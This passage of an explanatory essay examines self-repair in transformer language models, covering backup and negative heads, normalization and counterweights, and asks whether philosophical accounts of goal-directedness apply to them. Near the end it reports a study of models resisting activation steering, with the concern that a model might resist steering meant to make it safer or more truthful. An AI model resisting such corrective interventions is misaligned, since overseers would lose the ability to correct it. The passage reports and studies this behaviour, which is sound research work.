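Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation that doesn't require heads to have failed during training. Their iterative inference hypothesis is that each layer reduces the error remaining in the prediction carried by the residual stream. For example, several heads may be able to copy a name. The first to do so also writes a signal that the task is complete, which stops later heads from copying the name again. Ablating the first head removes both its copy and its signal, so a later head copies the name instead.

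On some texts, the earlier head attends to the wrong place or copies too weakly, and a later head that compensates lowers the loss. Training may have selected the later head's response for those texts. The later head would then also respond to an ablation of the earlier head, because the ablation leaves the residual stream in a similar state.

For their first piece of evidence, Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the same head reads, and ran the model again. Adding three times the original output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium reduced the head's direct effect, in proportion to the amount added. They call such heads self-repressing and suggest that these heads write a signal that their task no longer needs doing.

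Adding a large vector to the stream also causes normalization to shrink everything else in the head's input. This shrinkage could account for part of the repression, but it cannot explain every case, because some heads contributed more instead. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the repression comes from shrinkage.

In a second experiment, Rushing and Nanda took the residual stream that the name movers of GPT-2 small read and gave it to the backup heads, which began copying names. Both groups evidently respond to the same state of the stream. But they note that the procedure is equivalent to zero-ablating every component between the two points, including name movers in the earlier layer. The same result would be expected if the name movers merely suppressed the backup heads, so the experiment is not evidence for a "task complete" signal over simple suppression.

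Broader research shows that transformers build up predictions gradually and often remain fairly accurate without their last layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) also found that in transformers that predict missing table entries, later layers compensated for the loss of a middle or late layer but not an early one. A small model that applied one block repeatedly performed about as well as a six-layer model. Repeated refinement can therefore be enough for that task, although an ordinary six-layer model may still divide the computation differently across its layers.

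Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against their hypothesis. In their experience, the network does not seem to repair induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on. They suggest that these tasks may be so basic that a model always has particular heads for them. Complex circuits, such as the one for the name task, also count against the hypothesis because their heads must run in a fixed order. If a previous-token head fails and a head several layers later does its job, the induction heads that needed the information may already have run.

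The counterexamples are uncertain. Measures based on direct effects would miss most repair of a previous-token head. Gong and colleagues used a different measure and found weak signs of repair after ablating induction heads.

Ahmad and colleagues provide some support for the idea that training shaped these responses on ordinary inputs. Their counterweights respond throughout the range of activations that occurs between true and false statements, so training had many chances to adjust the response. They also found the response in the base versions of their models, so instruction tuning did not create it. Neither finding shows that the response lowered the loss. One could test this directly by collecting ordinary texts on which an earlier head copies too weakly, then checking whether the backup heads contribute more there and whether their extra contribution improves the prediction.

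### Why negative heads form

Part of the self-repair in the name task comes from heads that suppress "Mary" less after an ablation, so we also need to ask why training produces heads that lower right answers. McDougall and colleagues offer three tentative theories.

Negative heads may curb overconfidence. Suppose a word is right nine times in ten and the model has only one alternative. If the model gives the word a probability of 99%, its average loss is 0.47, because the loss is very large when the word is wrong. At 90% the average loss is 0.33. A head that lowers the probability from 99% to 90% therefore reduces the average loss, even though it makes the prediction worse nine times in ten. Wang and colleagues had also speculated that negative heads help the model hedge.

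McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the model's predictions less concentrated and reduces its overconfidence, whereas most heads do the opposite. (In one sentence of their appendix, they write that the model becomes underconfident when they remove the head, which contradicts this finding and is probably a slip.) They caution that the effect on confidence could be incidental. They propose testing the theory by examining the texts on which the head helps most, especially at checkpoints where it is just forming, and checking whether the model was extremely confident of a wrong word.

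The second theory is that negative heads correct naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear again once a text has used them, so early in training a model may learn to repeat words indiscriminately. Heads that suppress the worst repetitions would then lower the loss. This theory predicts that copying develops before suppression.

Dahiya and Blondin found that order in three Pythia models. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name in 32% of cases, well below chance, while its loss on general text was still falling. Replacing the outputs of a set of copying heads with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80. The head that later suppresses "John" put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" at step 2,000, but 85% a thousand steps later.

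They then copied that head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. In the two larger models, the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap. Suppression was therefore useful at the stage when copying did harm.

This supports the order that the theory predicts, but it doesn't show what causes that order. Dahiya and Blondin say that suppression may become useful only once copying exists, or that the training data may determine the order in some other way. They suggest altering how copying develops during training to see whether suppression also changes. The heads they studied also differ from head 10.7 because they make the incorrect name less likely.

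McDougall and colleagues' last theory is that negative heads counteract a built-in tendency to predict the current token again. Models like GPT-2 small have this tendency because they use the same vectors to encode tokens and to compute logits. The strongest negative heads the team found are in models of this type. Weaker ones occur in Pythia, which uses separate vectors, so the theory cannot be the whole explanation. If it is right, negative heads should attend mostly to the current token early in training.

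One of their observations fits all three theories, so it doesn't help choose between them. Head 10.7 suppresses function words such as "of" and "the" least. The model's vectors for these words tend to be short, which leaves less confidence to curb and less built-in repetition to cancel. Seeing "the" once also hardly makes another "the" more likely.

On any of these theories, self-repair is a by-product. Training favoured the head because it suppresses strong or repeated predictions. When an ablation weakens a prediction, the head suppresses that prediction less, whether it was right or wrong. Restoring right answers therefore cannot explain the head's behaviour.

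McDougall and colleagues also warn that the reason a head formed may differ from the main way it lowers the loss in the finished model. Head 10.7 might have begun by correcting naive copying and survived because it reduces overconfidence. Philosophers face the same choice when they decide whether a trait's function depends on why it first arose or on why it was recently maintained. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), argued that it depends on recent selection.

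### Repair by rescaling

Normalization has the clearest history of the mechanisms because engineers add it to keep activations at a steady scale, which makes large networks easier to train. Wright's account of function also covers artefacts, and on that account the function of normalization is to control scale.

Training does affect how much normalization repairs, because it aligns the outputs of components that support the same tokens. This alignment improves prediction, and the repair is a by-product of the alignment and the rescaling together. If so, repair by normalization should appear in training as soon as several components favour the same token, without a separate period of learning, and its size at every checkpoint should follow from the logit and the change in scale.

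Rushing and Nanda report that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, but that this mechanism made them more cautious. An ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and training never prepared the model to respond sensibly there. They suspect that many other cases of self-repair may also be side effects, though they do not claim that all are.

### Experiments on training itself

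Little research directly addresses these explanations. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured self-repair across training checkpoints, or compared it between models that differ only in dropout rate. Existing studies of training track heads, circuits or stored facts, but don't measure how the network responds to an ablation at each stage.

Even a complete record of when self-repair appears would not show that training selected for it, because a by-product can appear at the same time as the thing that produces it. A more direct test would be to resume training from a checkpoint, leaving out the texts on which a backup head makes up for a weak name mover. If the head gradually stopped responding to ablations but kept its other abilities, that would mean those texts had been maintaining the response. If it still responded as before after long training, the response would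 more likely be a by-product of something else the head does.

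## Whether "compensating" describes a goal

A full history of how training produced the backup heads would not settle whether the finished network pursues a goal. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes a family of theories in which having a goal depends on how a system works now, so even a machine that came together by accident could have one. "Compensating" might therefore be literally true of GPT-2 small even if its backup heads have no selected-effect function as backups. Whether it is depends on what a goal requires, and philosophers and AI researchers have given several answers that can be applied to the known mechanisms of self-repair.

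### Control by the margin of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early text of cybernetics, calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its movement leads to no particular end state.

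They admitted that "can interpret" is vague. They were more precise about systems with negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour. In its simplest form, this is

correction = k × (target − reading)

where k determines how strongly the system responds. A heating system with a target of 20°C would heat twice as hard at 18°C as at 19°C and stop at 20°C. The heat raises the reading, and the new reading determines the next correction.

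Some purposeful acts get no feedback once they are under way. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues still class the strike as purposeful. They hold that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point, and the snake gets those signals before it strikes.

They also saw no conflict between purpose and determinism, since a torpedo obeys physical laws all the way to its target. Finding a mechanism for self-repair therefore does not rule out a goal. In a thermostat, for example, the mechanism can be a metal strip that bends as it warms, and the strip explains how the thermostat keeps a room at 20°C. An argument against a goal has to show that the mechanism lacks something a goal requires.

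### A marble in a bowl

Later accounts put less weight on feedback and more on the pattern of behaviour. Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel each developed one in the decades after the war. Tugby sums up their common idea in two conditions:

- Plasticity: the system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
- Persistence: when something disturbs the system, within limits, the system changes in ways that keep it on course for that outcome.

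The human body meets both conditions for a temperature of 37°C, which it maintains in different surroundings and after sudden changes in the weather.

Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side after any gentle push, yet has no goal. Nagel's 1977 reply to such cases was that, in a goal-directed system, the disturbing and restoring influences must be independent of each other except where the system itself links them. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms cut the steam to an engine as the engine speeds up. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the machine is put together, not from a law of nature.

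Bedau answers that the marble passes this test as well. If someone shatters the bowl, a push no longer produces a matching force back toward the bottom, so the link between push and force also depended on how the parts fitted together. He faults the whole approach for trying to define goals without reference to value. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* also challenges the favourite example, arguing that the governor does not keep the engine's speed constant.

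Normalization in a transformer is like the marble in that it brings the residual stream to a standard size, whatever the stream's length and whatever changed it. It also meets Nagel's condition, because nothing forces a network to rescale its stream. When Baroni and colleagues removed this step from GPT-2, the stream's length no longer affected the scale. If normalization has a goal on these accounts, it is a stream of standard size. Recovering a logit is a side effect, which can be harmful when the logit belongs to a wrong token.

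One could instead take the whole model as the system and its preference for "Mary" as the outcome. That preference persists when researchers ablate the three name movers, but not when they feed the model the wrong position for the repeated name. Ablating heads in early layers also usually does more damage than their direct effects would suggest. Failing under some conditions doesn't rule out a goal, since the body also fails to hold 37°C in extreme cold, but withstanding the loss of particular late heads is a narrow basis for saying that the model protects its answer.

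Any goal a system has is also harder to identify when the system falls short of it, as in partial self-repair. Tugby discusses a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but equally that of catching a bird. The usual remedy is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse or a bird appeared. The equivalent for a network is to vary the answer and the upstream signals separately and see which the response follows.

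### Treating a system as an agent

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) focused on the person predicting a system rather than on the system itself. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the position on the board. Dennett called this the intentional stance, an alternative to reasoning from the program's design or the physics of the hardware. The stance is justified when its predictions succeed. He was willing to apply it to a thermostat, as a very simple case.

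Dennett also explained, in *Brainstorms* (1978), how to use such language without leaving an unexplained mind inside the explanation. The method is to divide the mind into less capable agents, then divide those into still simpler ones, until each has a job that a machine could do. Research on the name task similarly divides "the model works out who receives the drink" into narrower jobs for groups of heads, and then reduces each head to multiplying vectors by fixed matrices.

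*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a stricter criterion, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. One can apply this criterion to a backup head without an experiment. Suppose researchers edited the head's output matrix so that copying "Mary" lowered the logit of "Mary". The head computes its attention before it writes its output, so it would still attend to "Mary" exactly as before, and its output would now make the answer worse. The same reasoning applies to negative heads, counterweights and normalization, because their responses do not depend on the effects of their outputs.

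A thermostat also fails this test. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room whenever the room is too cold. The thermostat comparison therefore supports attributing a goal to self-repair under the 1943 account but not under this one.

Training complicates this conclusion, because if researchers reversed the head's output and then resumed training, gradient descent would change the head's weights until the head stopped harming the model's predictions. The network and its training process together might therefore qualify as an agent. But this change would serve to lower the loss on the training text, and it would come from the training process, which has ended by the time anyone ablates a head.

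### What the responses depend on

A controller compares a reading with a target. The researchers know the right answer is "Mary", but the model has no separate copy of that answer to compare its output with. Its nearest thing to a target is the S-inhibition heads' record of which name to avoid. The reading would then be how strongly the residual stream already favours the other name, "Mary". If the backup heads compared the two, they should copy "Mary" more whenever the stream favours it less.

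For most backup heads, the evidence already described is against compensation being a goal. McDougall and colleagues' edited outputs and Gong and colleagues' control with the wrong heads both suggest that these heads respond to something the name movers specifically write, rather than to a shortfall in the answer.

A defender of the view that compensating is a goal can reply that controllers often rely on proxies. A thermostat measures the temperature of its own sensor, so a lamp that warms the sensor can leave the room cold. Similarly, the unidentified part of the name movers' output might be a proxy for "a name has been copied". But this explanation makes the same predictions as simple suppression, in which the name movers write something that reduces the backup heads' attention. The predictions would differ only if the backup heads also responded to other signs that the answer was missing.

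Negative heads respond to the prediction itself, so they come closer to measuring what a system would need to track in order to compensate. But if head 10.7 has a goal, it is to limit predictions of repeated words, not to restore them.

Counterweights are the most interesting case, because they can look exactly like controllers. Multiplying out the formula for negative feedback gives

correction = (k × target) − (k × reading)

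A simple controller's output is a constant plus a negative multiple of the incoming signal, and Ahmad and colleagues fitted a law of the same form to their counterweights. They call self-repair a passive release, but a heating system is also sensitive to temperature before anyone opens a window. One would expect a simple controller to have a linear response that is already present in the intact system.

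A controller and a counterweight can still differ in their targets. A controller's correction is zero when the reading reaches its target, so the equivalent point for a counterweight is the dose at which it contributes nothing. The Gemma neuron that raises the logit of "wrong" contributed −2.14 in the intact model (dose +1) and +1.09 when the core's signal was fully reversed (dose −1). A straight line between these points crosses zero at a dose of about −0.33. If the neuron were a controller, its target would be a core signal that favours the wrong verdict at about a third of normal strength. A component that protects the right verdict should have a target at or above the intact level.

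This calculation does not cover every counterweight. A counterweight that contributes nothing at dose +1 and more at lower doses would have its target exactly where a component that protects the answer should have it. Such counterweights are consistent with the law, and the backup heads come closer to this pattern than the featured neurons do. Computing the same crossing point for all 52 counterweights in the true-or-false experiments would show how common the pattern is there.

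Two other findings by Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights respond to more than one neuron's output. In models with two core neurons, disturbing both changed the later components more than disturbing either alone. A separate change to the model, learned without reference to which statements were true, also produced responses in the same components. These findings are slight evidence of persistence, since different disturbances led to similar changes. But the components may be responding to a signal that both disturbances weakened, and neither finding shows that they respond to the verdict.

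### Wrong answers and overshoot

If the network were protecting right answers, it should not protect wrong ones. Normalization and copy suppression fail this test because they treat right and wrong words alike. Nobody knows whether counterweights pass it, because Ahmad and colleagues kept only pairs of statements that the model judged correctly and never measured what happens when the core supports a wrong verdict. Their law suggests that weakening the core in that case would release support for the wrong verdict.

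Researchers could run the same test on the backup heads by extending an existing experiment. Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 small favour "John" by giving it S-inhibition outputs from sentences with the two names swapped. If researchers then ablated the name movers, the backup heads might increase the logit of "John", as they normally do for "Mary". That seems likely if the backup heads rely on the same record of positions as the name movers.

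Such a result would show that the heads' goal could not be "the right answer". It would not prove that they have no goal, since a heating system with a faulty dial holds the wrong temperature as firmly as the right one. At most, one could say that a backup head supplies whichever name the S-inhibition heads have not ruled out, which is what a name mover does.

Overshoot is also weak evidence against a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare badly damped feedback to the movements of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, who lifts a glass of water in wider and wider swings until it spills. The patient has a goal despite overshooting. A controller is distinguished by how it responds to overshoot, since it should reverse its correction after the next reading.

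Self-repair sometimes overshoots, and later steps may not correct it. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit on some tokens. When the final normalization causes this, no later step can reverse it. If a backup head in layer 10 overshoots, head 11.10 may suppress the stronger prediction a little more. But head 11.10 also suppresses strong predictions in the intact model, so it would lower the logit for "Mary" even if the backup heads had replaced only part of what the ablation removed.

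### No loop within a pass

A backup head's output doesn't change its own input, whereas a heating system's output changes the temperature reading that controls it. By the time the head writes to the residual stream, the layers it reads from have finished processing that token, and the head doesn't run again until the model processes another one. Rushing and Nanda had to add a head's output to its input themselves and rerun the model to see how the head responds to its own output.

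Whether a head can compensate also depends on where the damage occurs. A heating system responds to a cold room whether the cause is an open window or a broken radiator, but head 10.6 cannot respond to the loss of a head in layer 11, which runs later, however much that loss weakens the answer.

The feedback loop might lie in the sequence of layers rather than in a single head. If Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis is right, twelve layers would do in one pass what a controller does in twelve rounds. The goal would then belong to the whole sequence, and each layer would need a signal showing how much work was left.

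According to Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, goal-directed behaviour must start in relation to a goal and adjust to disturbances, and must also end in a way that reflects success or a decision to give up. The "task complete" signal in Rushing and Nanda's hypothesis would provide such an ending, but so far nothing distinguishes that signal from simple suppression.

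The snake's strike is a better comparison for a single head. A backup head uses information that earlier heads gathered, acts once and gets no feedback on the result. Such behavior could still count as purposeful under the 1943 classification, but the comparison fits an ordinary name mover head equally well, so it gives no reason to think that a backup head aims to make up for a failure.

A language model does have a feedback loop when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for predicting the next. Most experiments on self-repair measure the prediction of a single token, so they end before that loop could have any effect.

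### Recovery from damaged input

Researchers have also studied how models perform when the text is damaged instead of the network. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then corrupted part of each sequence, for example by replacing some numbers with others. Although trained only on clean sequences, the models often still gave the right next number. One model was still 50% accurate with 40% of the positions corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90% of the positions corrupted.

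To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran the corrupted text and replaced the model's internal state at selected positions with its state from the clean text. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, replacing the state at a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing it at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing it at intact positions had the larger effect. In the last layers, almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. They found a similar shift in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

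They describe this as a two-phase process associated with repair, but part of the pattern follows from how transformers work. Before any attention layer has run, an intact position holds the same numbers in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing. Attention then carries the difference to other positions, and the model's answer is computed from the last position. Some movement toward that position should therefore appear even on texts where the model fails to recover.

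Recovery here may not involve compensation. The sequence 2, 4, ?, 8, 10 can be continued without the missing number. A model that draws on many positions can get the right answer from those that remain, which would be robustness without self-repair. The ablation results fit this reading, since removing four, six or all eight heads in a single layer had little effect on accuracy when averaged over the layers Garg and Beck tested.

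The study is still useful for thinking about goals because it shows robust behaviour that nobody trained for directly. The small models learned to predict numbers from clean examples, and in doing so also became tolerant of errors. Garg and Beck distinguish this recovery from self-repair after an internal ablation.

They also found limits that anyone making a strong claim about a goal would have to explain. Accuracy fell steadily as corruption increased. In the language models, a simple classifier given only the state after the first block could often predict which texts the model would fail on. It ranked a failure above a success 78% of the time on average. Much of the outcome therefore seems to depend on the damage itself, before most layers can respond.

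### Recovery through generated text

The clearest case of a model returning to its task involves the loop in which the model reads the text it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic while the models answered questions. They used activation steering, adding a fixed vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at every token. They adjusted the vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

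In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward human body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A separate judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included an irrelevant law from optics.

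Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and the last attempt was better than the first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all trials. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would exclude answers that drifted back to the topic without one.

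McKenzie and colleagues contrast this with the hydra effect, where later layers compensate silently within a single forward pass. Unlike in the single-pass cases, the prompt here contains a question that can serve as a target, and the model can read its own off-topic answer. After a restart, it also reads the new text, so its output affects what it does next.

A control experiment supports this account of what triggers the restart. The researchers gave the opening of a steered answer to the same model without steering and let it continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, without any mechanism that detects the steering itself.

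They then asked what keeps the answer on topic after the restart, since the steering continues. For 447 recoveries, they scored how relevant the steered model's text was under three conditions:

| Text before or during the steered continuation | Relevance score |
| --- | --- |
| No preceding answer | 8.7 |
| Unsteered, on-topic text of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

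On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own corrected text raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic words explain roughly half of the improvement. To explain the rest, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than ordinary on-topic text, that restarting may activate other internal mechanisms, or that the model may use the steering as a clue to what it should avoid.

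Selection may account for some of the other half. By their definition, a recovery counts only if the restart improved the answer, so the corrected texts came only from successful restarts. The on-topic texts in the comparison were not filtered this way. A fairer comparison would include every restart, whether or not it helped.

The researchers also looked for internal features involved in restarts, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They picked 26 features that differed between matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting all 26 to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features of similar strength did not reduce recoveries. However, only about half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text, and the rest were less active. This is evidence that some internal features contribute to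 restarts, but not that the model contains an off-topic detector.

The intentional stance gives us a useful prediction here without requiring any knowledge of heads or neurons. If the model is trying to answer the question, telling it to watch for distractions should help. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%.

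The instruction raised the number of attempts, but the share that succeeded stayed at around half. Similarly, after training on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often but was no better at improving its answer. McKenzie and colleagues therefore caution that a model can learn to write correction phrases without becoming better at correcting itself.

Researchers also sometimes steer models to make them more truthful or safer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish such steering from an attack, though they have not yet tested this case. If the model resisted beneficial steering just as readily, its resistance would serve the task set by the prompt, regardless of what the people steering it intended.

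### Goals that grow back

In his 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes that a system possesses a goal, and has not merely adopted it, if its ordinary operation would restore the goal and its control over behaviour after a deletion. If the explicit statement of a goal, such as a line in the prompt, were deleted from most current AI systems, he argues, nothing would bring the goal back, whereas a person who somehow lost the part of the brain that stored a commitment to honesty would probably recover it from habits, memories and relationships.

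Goertzel makes this measurable by defining a number that shows how far the system is from holding the goal securely. The system's normal activity must bring that number back toward zero, and damage may raise it only in proportion to the size of the damage. Researchers could then delete parts of a copy of the system, record how long it takes to recover, and work out how much damage each goal can survive. Goertzel has set out the mathematics for his own agent software, but the experiments have not yet been done.

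The model's weights stay fixed during self-repair, so nothing grows back and there is no recovery time to measure. The ablation also removes a means of copying names, not a representation of a goal. Self-repair is therefore a weaker example than it sounds, although the gradual response of the backup heads resembles the second condition. A closer test would be to ablate the heads, resume training and see whether the model regains the same ability, but then the training process would be restoring it.

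Goertzel's conditions also fail to exclude the marble. Suppose the dial shows how much energy the marble has above its resting state. Friction turns the dial down, and a push turns it up in proportion to the energy added. Goertzel can exclude the marble by requiring that what returns be a goal that controls behaviour, but then we can apply the definition only if we already know which states are goals.

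### What purposive words have added to the research

Rushing and Nanda's work shows how word choice can shape an investigation. They first assumed that the repair was intentional, but dropped that assumption after finding that normalization contributes to it. They still think self-repair reveals something about how models work, because it occurs in so many of them.

Rushing and Nanda also revised the distinction between name movers and backups. On more varied text, they saw backup heads moving names even when nothing had been ablated. Researchers had first thought of the two as meaningfully different components, and the word "backup" encouraged people to expect heads that sit idle until something fails.

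Where the two descriptions make different predictions, the mechanistic one has been more accurate. If the network were protecting its answer, we would not expect it to respond when researchers ablate head 10.7, because that ablation makes the right name more likely. Copy suppression predicts that head 11.10 will then push the name back down, and McDougall and colleagues' results suggest that it does. One could say instead that the network is protecting a suitable level of confidence, but a goal that is revised to fit each new result no longer predicts anything.

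Dennett compared talk of signals and messages inside a system to a loan of intelligence that a later explanation has to repay. Researchers have largely provided that explanation for "copy suppression", since they can describe in terms of matrices how head 10.7 finds a predicted word and lowers its logit. They have only partly explained "backup", because nobody has identified most of the name movers' output that suppresses the backup heads. "Self-repair" covers several mechanisms, and for normalization the term wrongly suggests that the arithmetic is aimed at preserving the answer.

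Borrowing the word "backup" was still useful, because it implies that a component may look unimportant until another one is gone. Gong and colleagues based a search method, conditional co-ablation, on that idea. A researcher who thought only in terms of negative gains might have designed the same search, but nobody had measured a gain when Wang and colleagues chose the word in 2022.
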